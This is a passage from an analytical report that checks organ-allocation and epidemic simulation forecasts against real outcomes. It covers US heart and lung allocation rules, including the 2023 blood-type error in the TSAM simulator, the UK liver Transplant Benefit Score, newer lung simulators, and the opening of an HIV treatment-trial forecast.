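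Treatment kept changing for years after 2018. Potel, Nguyen and colleagues found that the share of patients with an Impella, a small temporary pump inside the heart, at the time of transplant rose from 4.2% in 2019 to 35.3% in 2024, while use of durable implanted pumps fell from 42.4% to 19.8%. Hospitals also responded differently, and Kim, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Association of center-level temporary mechanical circulatory support use and waitlist outcomes*, concluded that the policy appeared to benefit patients at centres that used temporary pumps heavily.

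### Deaths on the waiting list

TSAM's prediction that fewer patients would die waiting appears to have been correct. A national study by Kilic and colleagues found better outcomes on the waiting list (HealthDay, *Outcomes Mixed After Heart Transplant Policy Change in the U.S*, 2020). *A Comprehensive Review of the 2018 United Network for Organ Sharing* (Quader, Patel and colleagues, 2025) reports that the death rate among the most urgent patients fell from 139 to 114 per 100 patient-years. Among patients on ECMO, the share who died waiting fell from 19.3% to 6.3%.

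These figures can't be used to check the size of the change TSAM forecast, because that forecast was for the whole waiting list. For the most urgent patients, TSAM predicted fewer deaths, down from 16 to 6, but a higher death *rate*, up from 191 to 228 per 100 patient-years. The predicted rate rose because these patients got hearts so quickly in the simulation that their total waiting time shrank more than their deaths did. The actual rate fell, but a forecast based on six deaths is too uncertain for this to count heavily against TSAM.

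The change in treatment also makes the actual fall in deaths harder to interpret. If a doctor puts a patient on ECMO who would have survived the wait on drugs, the death rate in status 1 falls even though no life has been saved. Quader and colleagues report that the share of new patients listed with statuses 1 to 3 rose from 25% to 35%, although patients were not clearly sicker overall. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival*, a study of high-urgency patients who were not on ECMO, found signs of more severe illness after the reform but less death or deterioration on the list, which supports a real benefit, at least for those patients.

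### Survival after transplant

In October 2020, Kilic and colleagues reported that one-year survival after transplant had fallen from 92.1% to 87.5%. If so, the share of recipients who died within a year would have risen by more than half, from 7.9% to 12.5%, a far larger rise than any in the TSAM forecast.

Longer follow-up did not confirm a fall of that size. *Survival machine learning methods for mortality prediction after heart transplantation* reports one-year survival of 91.5% before the reform and 90.9% for transplants up to June 2021, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Incomplete records may explain the early result. The registry can receive news of a death quickly, but it often receives confirmation that a patient is alive only after a scheduled follow-up, so early counts can understate survival.

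Results beyond the first year are mixed. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* reports similar three-year survival before and after the reform among high-urgency patients not on ECMO. *Survival trends in heart transplant patients supported on ECMO and IABP* found that survival to 1,000 days fell from 86.3% to 83.9% among all recipients not on ECMO. The policy may not have caused this drop, because the later group faced the COVID-19 pandemic, which was especially dangerous for people taking drugs that suppress the immune system.

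TSAM predicted the change in one-year deaths after transplant well, although its death rate under the old rules was about a quarter too high. It forecast a rise of 3 to 9%, and the actual share of recipients who died rose by about 7%, from 8.5% to 9.1%. A forecast of no change would also fit the data.

TSAM may have got this right partly because two errors offset each other. It greatly underestimated how many recipients would be on ECMO before transplant, but it also assumed that they would do as badly as earlier ECMO patients. Their 1,000-day survival instead rose from 71.1% to 81.0%. They may have benefited from shorter waits, a possibility Uccellini had raised, or doctors may have started using ECMO for less ill patients.

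### Modelling doctors who respond to the rules

A simulator that allowed for this response would need a submodel for treatment as well as for accepting organs. For each patient, it could give the probability that the doctor uses a temporary pump as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × severity + c × waiting time saved))

Here *c* measures how strongly doctors respond to the priority that a pump gives a patient. Replaying old treatment records under any new rule amounts to setting *c* to zero.

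To estimate *c*, analysts need cases in which the reward for using a pump changed but the patients did not, as in the intensive care study. The adjusted odds that a patient at a transplant centre received a pump were 2.19 times as high after the reform as before. This is equivalent to adding 0.78 (the natural logarithm of 2.19) to the sum in the formula's brackets. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.13 to 4.24, so the added amount could be anywhere from 0.12 to 1.44. Analysts should therefore run the simulator with a range of values. Before 2018, SRTR could have looked for a similar estimate by comparing treatment before and after the 2006 reform, or between areas with long and short waits.

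The submodel also needs a measure of severity that doesn't depend on treatment. The 2018 rules help because they require centres to submit recent test results whenever they justify a patient's status. *Two-Year Monitoring of Heart Allocation* (Bradbrook and Lindblad, 2021) and *Five-Year Monitoring of Heart Allocation* (Martinez and Lindblad, 2024) break down new listings by the criterion that qualified each patient for a status. Those counts could show how the response developed over time, and a separate term for each centre could capture the differences that Kim and colleagues found.

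The program would then have to run in a loop. As more patients get pumps, the queue in status 2 grows and a pump shortens the wait by less, so there is less reason to use one. Analysts would simulate the waits, update the treatments and repeat until neither changed. They would also need to estimate how a pump affects a patient who would otherwise have stayed on drugs, because the survival of earlier pump patients is a poor guide to that effect.

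Some of this was technically possible before the reform. Colvin, Miranda-Herrera and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of increased time at the highest urgency category*, had edited patient histories in TSAM to test a longer period of top priority for patients with implanted pumps. SRTR could have edited treatments similarly, for example by moving a tenth or a quarter of patients from drugs to balloon pumps. It would have had to guess the size of the shift, a weakness SRTR staff later criticised in the altered LSAM runs, but the committee would have seen how much its forecast depended on doctors not changing treatment in response to the new rules. Analysts could still run a stricter test by fitting a treatment submodel to records up to 2017 and checking whether it predicts the 14-point excess in status 2 listings that followed.

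## UK livers: offering by predicted benefit from 2018

The US rules for livers and hearts rank patients mainly by urgency. Since 20 March 2018, the UK has ranked most adults waiting for a liver by predicted benefit, meaning how much longer they are likely to live with a transplant than without one. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation in the UK, used a simulation to help choose this rule, which it calls the National Liver Offering Scheme.

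Before the scheme, each liver went first to the transplant centre that served the donor's hospital, and the centre picked the patient. Centres still pick the patient for livers donated after circulatory death (DCD), as *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* explains. The scheme covers livers donated after brain death (DBD). Patients with sudden liver failure and a few other groups come first. A random draw then assigns about 90% of the remaining livers to people with chronic liver disease or liver cancer, in order of their Transplant Benefit Score, and the other 10% to patients whose main problem the score doesn't capture, such as unbearable itching.

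### What the score measures

The methods paper for a later revision, NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021), defines the score as the difference between two predictions:

score = M2 − M1

M2 is the patient's expected survival over the next five years with a liver from this donor. M1 is their expected survival over the same five years if they stay on the list. The score is M2 minus M1, so a patient with an M2 of 1,600 days and an M1 of 300 scores 1,300. Nobody can score more than about 1,826, the number of days in five years.

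Both predictions come from a standard type of survival model that starts with a baseline curve S₀(t), the chance that a reference patient is still alive after time t. The model then adjusts the curve for each patient:

S(t) = S₀(t)^exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

The x's are facts such as age and blood results, and the b's are weights estimated from past patients. The area under the adjusted curve is the expected survival. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* counts 21 characteristics of the patient and seven of the donor.

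M1 is the harder prediction. The original version used data on 4,827 people who joined the list between 2006 and 2012. Centres tended to transplant the sickest patients, who then dropped out of the data when their risk of death was high, so a simple analysis would make waiting look safer than it is. The statisticians corrected for this by giving more weight to patients who resembled those who had left for a transplant. They also had little data on survival beyond two years, because by then most patients had received a liver, died or left the list.

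### Replaying three rules

The designers simulated allocation on a separate group of patients whose data had not been used to build either model. They compared three rules, which offered each liver to the patient with the greatest need (M1 alone), the longest expected survival after transplant (M2 alone) or the greatest benefit. The two main outcomes were deaths on the waiting list and total life-years. According to *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, the benefit rule reduced waitlist deaths compared with centres' own choices and produced the most life-years.

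NHS Blood and Transplant ran the replay again in 2021, using 1,194 patients and 559 livers from the scheme's first full financial year. The results paper, also titled *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021), reports that a simulation of the score then in force predicted 49 patients would die or become too sick for a transplant, compared with 61 in reality. The scheme was already operating that year, so the gap is a level error of −12, or about 20%.

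In this replay, the first compatible patient always accepted the liver, whereas the US simulators allow for refusals. The replay gave 556 of the 559 livers to patients, and in the three versions with detailed results, as many cancer patients received a liver as reached the top of the list. In practice, NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (October 2025) shows that, outside the first wave of COVID-19, 4,910 livers reached the stage for non-emergency patients, and only 2,598 of them (53%) went to a patient the scheme had named. One patient received 34 offers. Once everyone had declined a liver, centres could take it for a patient of their choice.

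The life-years are sums of predicted survival, calculated with the same kind of models as the score, so a rule that ranks patients by predicted gain should do well on them. If the models misjudge a group of patients, the ranking and the life-years can both be wrong in the same way.

### Deaths on the waiting list

The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change. Waitlist mortality fell significantly in the first two years, and survival from the date of listing improved, while survival after transplant did not worsen.

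The 90-month review allows a check over a longer period. Its earlier groups were chosen so that their follow-up ended before the scheme began. The table combines the review's yearly counts.

| Joined the list | Transplanted within one year | Died or too sick within one year | Died or too sick within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 to March 2017 (2016 for two-year figures) | 67% | 10.9% | 12.9% |
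| March 2018 to March 2020 | 72% | 7.1% | 9.0% |
| March 2020 to March 2021 | 61% | 11.5% | 13.7% |
| March 2021 to September 2024 (2023 for two-year figures) | 60% | 8.7% | 11.8% |

The early fall in the share of patients who died or became too sick for a transplant is probably real. Before the scheme, that share stayed at 10 to 11% even as the share transplanted within a year rose from 65% to 71%, so more transplants alone had not reduced it. It then dropped to 6% among patients who joined the waiting list in the scheme's first year.

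The 2020/21 figures are a poor test of the scheme. NHS Blood and Transplant suspended offers to named patients from 27 March to 9 July 2020, and centres could use livers for any urgent patient. Four centres closed temporarily to adults the following winter.

The later years are harder to judge. Fewer patients died or became too sick for a transplant within a year than before 2018, even though fewer received one, which suggests that livers were still going to people at high risk. But 26% were still waiting after a year, up from 17%, and some of them died in the second year. Over two years the improvement shrank to about 1 percentage point, which could easily be due to chance. By then, the scheme may have been delaying deaths more than preventing them.

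Supply also fell, from 819 DBD liver transplants in the year before the scheme to an average of about 657 a year over the next seven and a half years. With fewer livers, the old rules would probably have led to more deaths than they did in 2014 to 2017, so a small improvement compared with those years may understate the scheme's benefit. The review has no comparison group for estimating the full benefit.

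The results also don't show that the score itself saved the lives. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out that most groups are expected to survive about 4.5 of the five years after a transplant, so M2 hardly affects the ranking. They suspect that deaths fell because the scheme measures need better, or because it replaced local lists with a national one. If they are right, a simpler rule based on need might have done as well.

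### Patients with liver cancer

The scheme's monitoring committee noticed that patients with liver cancer were receiving few named offers, and a working group began to revise the score after November 2019. The table gives five results from the 2021 replay, which showed how large the problem was.

| 2018/19 patients and livers | Died or too sick | Livers for cancer patients | Life-years |
|---|---|---|---|
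| What actually happened | 61 | 66 (12%) | – |
| Score then in force | 49 | 26 (5%) | 4,086 |
| Same score, different baseline year for cancer | 50 | 104 (19%) | 3,778 |
| Version with the fewest deaths | 42 | 126 (23%) | 3,725 |
| Version recommended | 48 | 82 (15%) | 3,886 |

Cancer patients made up 21% of the list but ranked first for only 5% of livers under the score. Much of this gap arose because the baseline survival curve for cancer varied greatly with the year patients had joined the list, and the designers had assigned all new patients to the earliest year, 2009. Switching to 2011 gave cancer patients four times as many livers but changed the number of deaths by one, so someone judging the scheme by total waitlist deaths would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

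The models could also produce results that made no medical sense. Narayanan and colleagues explain that, for two otherwise identical patients, the score was based on a longer predicted survival without a transplant for the one with cancer. NHS Blood and Transplant had fitted separate models to patients with and without cancer, so the fault was not obvious from either model's weights. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023) used the problem to argue for more transparency.

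In practice, cancer patients had better access to transplants than the score was designed to give them. The quarterly figures in the 90-month review imply that about 80% of those who joined the list in the scheme's first year had a transplant within twelve months, compared with about 74% in 2014 to 2017. Many probably received DCD livers, or DBD livers that centres had declined for the named patients. The replay did not predict this because it excluded DCD livers and assumed that every offer was accepted.

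The working group recommended a version with new baseline curves. For cancer, these used published survival figures for people with early tumours who might have been suitable for a transplant but never had one. The group rejected versions that ranked cancer patients first for less than 10% of livers or for more than 21%, which was their share of the list. One of the rejected versions had the fewest simulated deaths. The recommended version ranked cancer patients first for 15% of livers, but because the group had ruled out figures outside that range, the 15% was partly a target and shouldn't count as a successful forecast.

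The new score took effect on 4 October 2022. In April 2025, a joint statement by seven patient charities, published as PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), asked whether the correction had worked. The 90-month review is inconclusive on this. The share of cancer patients transplanted within a year of joining the list rose only from about 64% for those who joined in 2021/22 to about 68% for those who joined in 2023/24, and these figures include livers that centres allocated themselves.

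### Why the score rises with age

Researchers later calculated scores from the records of 2,093 people with chronic liver disease assessed at Edinburgh's transplant unit, supplemented with synthetic data. Patients aged 60 and over were no sicker than those aged 25 to 49 on the standard British and American measures, yet their predicted benefit was almost twice as large.

| Median prediction, in days | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 and over |
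|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant (M1) | 861 | 263 |
| Survival with a transplant (M2) | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Score | 706 | 1,317 |

(The scores differ slightly from M2 minus M1 because each figure is a separate median.)

An older patient could score high enough to expect a liver offer without being ill enough to meet the usual minimum for joining the waiting list. Many younger patients had to be severely ill to reach the same score.

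Critics object to the five-year limit because a 30-year-old who might gain decades from a transplant gets credit for five years at most. A patient group warned of this in 2015. The designers chose five years because longer follow-up was not readily available. The simulations appear to have had the same limit, since 4,086 life-years among 1,194 patients is only 3.4 years each. If so, they could not have exposed the problem.

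The gap in M1 is surprisingly large. It implies that, even within five years, younger patients would survive more than three times as long without a transplant as older patients with equally severe disease. The Edinburgh researchers warn that short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data may have distorted the predictions. But some priority for older patients may be justified. Death rates on the list evened out across age groups after the scheme began, which suggests that older patients had previously faced a higher risk.

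The working group knew in 2021 that its recommended version would send more livers to older patients. It attributed this to better access for cancer patients, who tend to be older. But compared with what actually happened, the simulation gave 39 more livers to people aged 60 and over and only 16 more to people with cancer. Better access for cancer patients can therefore explain only part of the shift, unless those chosen in the simulation were also much older than the real recipients.

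The *Financial Times* quoted a liver specialist who said that patients under 45 could never score high enough for priority. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that it was incorrect to say that nobody under 40 could receive a liver through the score. Over three financial years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 had done so, and another 285, two-thirds of the total, had received a liver by other routes. These figures refute the claim that younger patients could never qualify, but they don't show whether the score treats them fairly.

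The first-year data support NHS Blood and Transplant to some extent. People aged 17 to 39 were 17% of the patients in the replay and received 16% of the livers in reality. They may still have waited longer. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm* cites NHS figures, reported by the BBC, in which younger patients waited an average of 156 days longer than those over 60. A longer wait would be expected if younger patients really are at lower risk, so the figure can't show whether M1 is accurate.

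Neither revision of the score removed the age effect. The 2022 update dealt mainly with cancer. On 23 May 2023, NHS Blood and Transplant stopped using hospital inpatient status in the score for patients without cancer, although this status had helped to predict their survival in the statistical analysis.

A larger redesign is now under way. In September 2025 PSC Support, a charity for people with a chronic disease of the bile ducts, responded to a draft from the committee reviewing the scheme. The draft recommended a simpler score based on need, extra points for certain diagnoses, an appeals process, and no longer using age as an unadjusted factor. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, reported that the committee had finished its work and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the next phase. Rowe had served on the working group that revised the score in 2021, and co-wrote both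 the cancer critique and the Edinburgh study. PSC Support wants those designing the new rules to identify which groups will lose out before the rules take effect. The 2021 replay already sorted its simulated transplants by age and diagnosis, so a new replay could help identify these groups, especially if it also modelled surgeons refusing offers.

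## US lungs: the composite score of 2023 and the blood type error

On 9 March 2023, the OPTN replaced the 250-mile lung circle with the composite allocation score, a single number out of 100 that sets the order of offers. SRTR had again used TSAM to forecast the effects, this time with recent data and almost two years in advance. But the simulation contained a mistake about blood types, and the lung committee relied on the result to decide how many points each type should get.

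### One score in place of ranked groups

The old rules sorted candidates into groups and used the lung allocation score (LAS) only to rank people within each group. One group consisted of patients within 250 nautical miles of the donor hospital who had the same blood type as the donor (Weiss and Hawkins, 2024, *Lung Continuous Distribution One Year Monitoring Report*). Everyone in that group ranked ahead of everyone in the next, however ill those in the next group were.

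The composite score puts all candidates in one list. Swanner (2023), in *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type*, gives the maximum points for each part:

| Part of the score | Points |
|---|---|
| Short expected survival without a transplant (one year) | 25 |
| Long expected survival after a transplant (five years) | 25 |
| Being under 18 | 20 |
| Having been a living donor | 5 |
| Blood type | 5 |
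| Antibodies that rule out donors (cPRA) | 5 |
| Height | 5 |
| Short distance and low travel cost | 10 |

Patients get points for blood type because it limits which lungs they can take. Type O patients can take lungs only from type O donors, who were 50% of lung donors in 2019. Type B patients could take lungs from 62% of donors, type A patients from 86%, and type AB patients from all of them. Patients of any blood type can take type O lungs, so type O patients compete with everyone for the only lungs they can use. The old rules protected them by generally offering lungs first to patients with the donor's blood type.

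The composite score replaced that protection with points. For a patient who cannot take lungs from a share x of donors,

points = 5 × (100^x − 1) / 99

This curve stays low until x is close to 1. That makes sense for antibodies, which can rule out 99% of donors, but no blood type rules out more than about half. Type O patients therefore got 0.455 points out of 5, only 0.4 more than type A patients.

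### The forecast and the decision

In *Continuous distribution simulations for lung transplant*, Wey, Miller and colleagues (2021) compared the old rules with six versions of the composite score. They ran each ten times with patients and donors from 2018 and 2019. Simulated waitlist deaths fell by 36% to 47%, depending on the version. The table shows the version the OPTN adopted.

| Outcome over two years | Old rules | Composite score |
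|---|---|---|
| Deaths on the waiting list | 435 | 260 |
| Deaths among type O patients | 237 | 119 |
| Transplants | 5,056 | 5,064 |
| Type O's share of transplants | 45.6% | 51.1% |
| Median distance (nautical miles) | 195 | 353 |

According to Swanner, the committee had considered giving blood type more weight to make sure type O patients had enough access. But the transplant rate for type O patients rose in all six simulations, so the committee concluded that extra points might disadvantage patients with other blood types. It decided to monitor transplants by blood type once the rules were in force.

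### Fewer transplants for type O

In the first three months after the change, transplants for type O patients fell from 308 to 276, or from 45.8% to 35.4% of all transplants, while transplants for every other blood type rose. The share of type O lungs that went to type O patients fell from 86.3% to 67.5%. Type O patients also waited longer. They were no sicker than other patients when they joined the list but were sicker by the time they received a transplant.

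The committee received these figures in July 2023. SRTR staff investigated and found that TSAM had allowed patients to receive lungs from donors of any blood type. The forecast gain for type O patients came from transplants that surgeons would not perform. HRSA's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase*, a notice from the federal agency that oversees the OPTN, says that the real matching system screened blood types correctly. But because of the simulation's error, the committee had left type O patients with less than half a point.

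The committee needed new points quickly, so it turned to a team associated with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which corrected the blood type fault in a modified version of TSAM. SRTR separately reordered real match lists from March to July 2023 using the proposed points. It assumed that each lung would go to the patient who now held the list position at which it had originally been accepted. The committee chose a scale that gives type O patients the full 5 points, type B 2.24 and type A 0.30. The board approved it on 22 September, after a two-week public consultation, and OPTN's *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (2023) gave 27 September as the expected start date.

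SRTR also estimated from its reordered lists that the median distance would rise from 359 to 409 nautical miles. Swanner warned that this might be slightly too high because centres might decline some distant lungs. According to HRSA's notice, the median was 379 miles in the three months before the correction and 417 in the three months after it, a rise of 38 miles compared with the 50 forecast.

### How many transplants did type O patients lose?

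The Chicago Tribune's *Error in new lung transplant algorithm harmed sick and dying patients* (2024) describes a dispute over the size of the shortfall in type O transplants. The OPTN had reported about 35 fewer than expected in the first three months. A University of Colorado team put the total at 138.

Much of the gap depends on which period and comparison are used. Over six months, type O transplants fell by 45, from 646 to 601, while lung transplants as a whole rose by 11.2%. If type O transplants had risen at the same rate, there would have been about 718, or about 117 more than there were. This shortfall is much closer to the Colorado estimate, and it is the better measure of harm because type O patients should have shared in the growing supply.

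The American Society of Transplant Surgeons complained in January 2024 that the OPTN had left the problem "hidden in plain sight" in the middle of a monitoring report. The OPTN replied that it had appropriately informed the people affected. It refused to publish its analysis of the causes, arguing that confidentiality encourages candour. Outsiders therefore know what the simulation did wrong, but not how the mistake got into the program or why nobody noticed it for two years.

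### What the correction achieved

In *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type*, Lyden, Valapour and colleagues (2025) compared adults on the waiting list in two 201-day periods. The first period, before the correction, ran from 10 March to 26 September 2023 and included 2,803 patients. The second ran from 27 September 2023 to 14 April 2024 and included 2,759. They adjusted for urgency, expected survival after transplant, height, antibodies and transplant centre.

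The transplant rate for type O patients rose by 29% (95% interval 13% to 47%), while the rates for the other types did not change significantly. A general rise in supply would probably have helped the other types too, which suggests that the new points caused the increase. The result was similar when the team used only the first four months of each period. Type O patients still had the lowest rate, although it rose from 0.40 to 0.52 times the pre-correction rate for similar type A patients.

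The team then estimated what would have happened if the corrected points had been in use from the start. They applied the later transplant rates to the earlier patients and scaled the rates to keep the total number of transplants the same.

| Blood type | Change in transplants | Change in deaths |
|---|---|---|
| O | +57.8 | −4.6 |
| A | −48.5 | +4.1 |
| B | −9.5 | +0.7 |
| AB | about 0 | 0 |

Total deaths came to about 105 with either the faulty or the corrected points, so on this estimate the error moved transplants and a few deaths from one group of patients to another. The figure of 58 is lower than the Colorado team's 138 partly because it compares the faulty points with the corrected ones, and these still left type O patients at a disadvantage.

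The estimate of deaths is less certain than the 29%, and the seven authors describe this part of the study as exploratory. The model gives patients with the same urgency and expected survival the same risk of dying, whatever their blood type. The number of transplants is also fixed, so total deaths could change only if lungs went to patients at higher or lower risk. The count stops on 26 September 2023, so it leaves out anyone who deteriorated during a longer wait and died later. All seven authors worked with SRTR, and Valapour had helped to prepare the original forecast.

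Transplant centres may have reduced the harm before the correction by asking a review board for exceptions, which give patients extra points. Weiss and Hawkins found that the number of registrations with an exception request rose from 169 to 307 in the first year of the composite score, and that monthly requests fell after the correction. Lyden and colleagues note that type O patients accounted for a disproportionate share of exceptions, so the gap might otherwise have been wider.

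The correction also narrowed the gap between tall and short patients. Before it, a patient 175 cm tall received a transplant at 1.65 times the rate of a similar patient 160 cm tall. Afterwards the ratio was 1.42, although the points for height had not changed. In a composite score, adding points for one characteristic changes how much the others affect a patient's rank.

OPTN (2024) reported that after the correction, type O recipients still had the highest median score at transplant, even when their blood type points were excluded. They still typically needed more points from other factors than recipients of other blood types.

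### Did deaths fall as forecast?

Weiss and Hawkins found that deaths and removals for being too sick fell 29% in the first year under the composite score, from 24 to 17 per 100 patient-years. TSAM had forecast 40% fewer deaths under the adopted version. Its simulated patients also spent about 11% more total time waiting, so the simulated death rate fell by about 46%. TSAM correctly predicted a fall and was closer than a forecast of no change, but it overestimated the size of the fall.

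The composite score probably accounts for only part of the 29% drop in deaths. The transplant rate rose by 16%, whereas TSAM had forecast a fall of about 10%. A larger supply of lungs would have reduced deaths under the old rules too, and waitlist mortality among adults had already been declining for a decade.

The blood type error does make the forecast less reliable. Type O patients accounted for 118 of the 175 deaths that TSAM predicted the new rules would prevent, and some of those patients survived in the simulation only because they received lungs they could not have used. Ignoring blood type also made it easier to get each lung to the sickest patient within reach than it could be in any real system. But type A, B and AB patients lost lungs to type O patients in the simulation, so TSAM probably forecast too many deaths among them.

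Lyden and colleagues cite OPTN figures showing that the death rate among type O patients also fell, by about 32%, between the last months of the old rules and the period under the new rules before the correction, even though their transplant rate fell by about 15%. This is probably because the composite score gave more priority to the most urgent patients, so the type O patients who did get lungs were more often those about to die. Chance may also account for some of the fall, since these periods lasted only about five and a half months. The committee had asked for new blood type points that would preserve the reduction in deaths seen in simulations of the composite score, so the MIT team's corrected program evidently still showed a reduction. The forecast that deaths would fall therefore holds up, but the 40% figure should be given little weight.

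Other forecasts had mixed results. TSAM predicted that the median distance would rise from 195 to 353 nautical miles, and it rose from 193 to 359 in the first four months. This was the most accurate forecast of a large change in any US lung simulation. TSAM also predicted that the transplant rate for children would more than double, from 1.15 to 2.77 per patient-year. In the first year, the rate rose only slightly for 12- to 17-year-olds and stayed about the same for younger children, though both groups were small.

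### Why the old rules hid the mistake

Comparing TSAM's results with past transplants would probably not have exposed the fault. In its simulation of the old rules, type O patients received 45.6% of transplants. Their actual share among adults was 45.0% from 2017 to 2019, according to data in *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies* (Shin, Tunc and colleagues, 2026).

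The likely reason is that the old rules put patients with the donor's blood type first. Bugacov, Cusmai and colleagues (2026), in *Identical versus compatible blood typing*, counted 32,761 adult lung transplants between 2005 and 2023, and in 93% of them the donor and recipient had the same type. The program would therefore have matched most lungs in the simulation to a suitable recipient before it reached anyone it should have excluded. The composite score removed that ordering, so patients with incompatible blood types could come near the top of the list.

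The simplest test would have been a table of simulated transplants by donor and recipient blood type. Any type O recipient of a lung from a type A, B or AB donor would have revealed the mistake. The blood type tables in the 128-page forecast report sort transplants only by the recipient's type. Swanner's proposal added the missing table to the real outcomes that the OPTN would monitor after the correction.

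Two figures already in the forecast should also have raised questions. Type O patients received at least 51% of transplants in all six versions of the composite score, but type O donors made up only about half of the supply. Even if every type O lung had gone to a type O patient, their share could hardly have exceeded 50%. (It could go slightly higher if surgeons split more pairs of type O lungs between two patients, or left fewer of them unused.)

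In the simulation of the adopted rules, type O patients had the highest transplant rate, 1.85 per patient-year, compared with 1.62 for type AB patients. This was even stranger because type AB patients could use twice as many donors and their blood type score was less than half a point lower. Under the old rules, the same program had ranked type AB first and type O last, as expected. Lyden and colleagues found that type AB patients were still well ahead in reality, even after type O patients had gained their full 5 points.

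### COMET-Lung

A team from Cleveland Clinic and Case Western Reserve University has since built another lung simulator, COMET-Lung. According to Cleveland Clinic's *New Transplant Simulation Model Framework Addresses Limitations of Current Models*, the simulator generates artificial donors and candidates each simulated day, using probabilities estimated from real data. Analysts can therefore simulate older donors or sicker candidates without waiting for new records. The model also assigns each candidate to a transplant centre, so it can represent differences in how centres respond to offers.

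The team ran COMET-Lung 1,000 times for 2018 and 2019. It produced 1.25 transplants and 0.162 deaths per year of waiting, compared with actual rates of 1.26 and 0.170. Its median distance was less accurate, at 202 nautical miles compared with an actual 165. The team then compared COMET-Lung with TSAM on type O's share of transplants in the six months before and after the composite score began. The last column shows the effect error calculated from their figures.

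| Type O's share of transplants | Old rules | Composite score | Change (points) | Effect error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 46.5% | 39.0% | −7.5 | – |
| TSAM | 45.6% | 51.1% | +5.5 | +13.0 |
| COMET-Lung | 45.1% | 37.1% | −8.0 | −0.5 |
| Forecast of no change | – | – | 0 | +7.5 |

TSAM was slightly more accurate than COMET-Lung under the old rules but far less accurate at predicting the effects of the change. It also predicted those effects less accurately than a forecast of no change.

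COMET-Lung's result is retrospective, not an advance forecast. Cleveland Clinic's *COMET*, the public code for the model, dates the team's paper to 2024, so the team could have known both the real outcome and the fault in TSAM. The re-run shows that a simulator with correct blood type screening can reproduce the fall, which supports SRTR's explanation, but the close match in size deserves less weight.

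Old data did not cause TSAM's worst error, although Cleveland Clinic presents COMET-Lung mainly as a remedy for old data. Type O's real share rose only from 45.0% in 2017 to 2019 to 46.5% just before the composite score began, so using more recent patients would have made little difference while the program did not account for blood type.

Medical Laboratory Observer's *Proposed scoring system may enhance equity in organ transplantation* reports that the team has also used a new simulator to test a different way of awarding points for blood type and height. If the OPTN adopts that proposal, anyone will be able to compare the simulator's published results with what happens.

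### MoLAPS and its validation

The newest lung simulator is MoLAPS, which Shin and colleagues at Virginia Tech and Duke University published in November 2026. Like TSAM, it replays real records, here those of 10,279 adult candidates and 8,289 donors from 2017 to 2019. The team adjusted six settings, including the maximum number of offers for each lung, until the model's results came close to the real figures for offers before acceptance, waiting time before transplant, unused lungs and patients still waiting at the end.

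The team then checked the model against the same three years. It produced 7,345 transplants, compared with 7,352 actual transplants, and 507 deaths on the waiting list, compared with 516. It also matched the number of unused lungs to within about one, but that was one of the figures the team had tuned it to match.

The results by patient group look better in the paper than they should. Shin and colleagues report no statistically significant difference between simulated and real recipients by age, ethnicity, diagnosis or blood type. The published p-values for age and blood type match a calculation that uses percentages instead of patient numbers, which treats 7,352 transplants as if there were only 100. With the actual numbers, the difference by age is far too large to be due to chance. The model gave patients aged 65 to 74 about 10% too few transplants. The difference by blood type is still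 not significant.

A harder test used patients from 2016, when DSAs still determined who got the first offer. MoLAPS applied the later circle rules to them and simulated 276 deaths, compared with the actual 163. Shin and colleagues expected some mismatch because the rules differed, and they treat the test as a check of robustness. It does not test whether MoLAPS can predict the effect of a rule change, because they did not simulate 2016 under the DSA rules. Another comparison covers March 2022 to February 2023, also before the composite score.

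All of these periods therefore come from years when a blood type fault could go unnoticed under the old rules. In MoLAPS, type O patients received 44.1% of transplants, compared with 45.0% in reality, so it was no closer than the faulty version of TSAM. Shin and colleagues tested the matching of donors to patients separately, which is a better reason to trust the model's handling of blood type. They also made the allocation rules a replaceable module, so other researchers could insert the composite score with its original points and check whether type O's share falls to about 39%. The check would be quick, since MoLAPS completes 100 runs of a two-year period in about five minutes.

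## Epidemics: HIV treatment trials and COVID-19 projections

None of the organ comparisons had a randomised control group, so researchers struggled to separate the effect of a new rule from that of extra donors, a pandemic or an earlier trend. Epidemiologists have occasionally been able to check their forecasts against randomised trials. In southern Africa, they forecast how an HIV programme would affect whole communities before a trial team randomly chose which communities would get it.

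### Universal HIV testing and treatment

Antiretroviral therapy (ART) can suppress HIV so thoroughly that people on treatment rarely pass it on. In a trial among couples, reported in 2011, starting ART early cut transmission by 96%. If health workers could find and treat nearly everyone with HIV in a town, new infections there should fall steeply.

The HPTN 071 trial, known as PopART, tested this idea between 2013 and 2018 in 21 urban communities in Zambia and South Africa, with about a million residents. The trial team sorted the communities into seven groups of three with similar locations and HIV rates. At public ceremonies, it then assigned one community in each group to each of three arms:

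| Arm | Yearly home visits offering HIV tests and help with treatment | Who could start ART |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Everyone with HIV |
| B | Yes | People eligible under national guidelines |
| C | No | People eligible under national guidelines |

Cori, Ayles and colleagues (2014) published a forecast in *HPTN 071 (PopART)* as the programme was getting under way. Their model divided adults into groups by sex, sexual risk, stage of infection and treatment, and used differential equations to calculate how people would move between the groups. They assumed that about 84% of people would accept a test and 84% of those who tested positive would seek treatment, so each year's visits would bring about 70% of untreated people into care. They also assumed that ART would make people 90% less infectious, that 10% of patients would stop taking it each year, and that sexual behaviour would stay the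 same. On these assumptions, the model predicted 61 to 62% fewer new infections over three years in arm A than in arm C, and 25 to 26% fewer in arm B.

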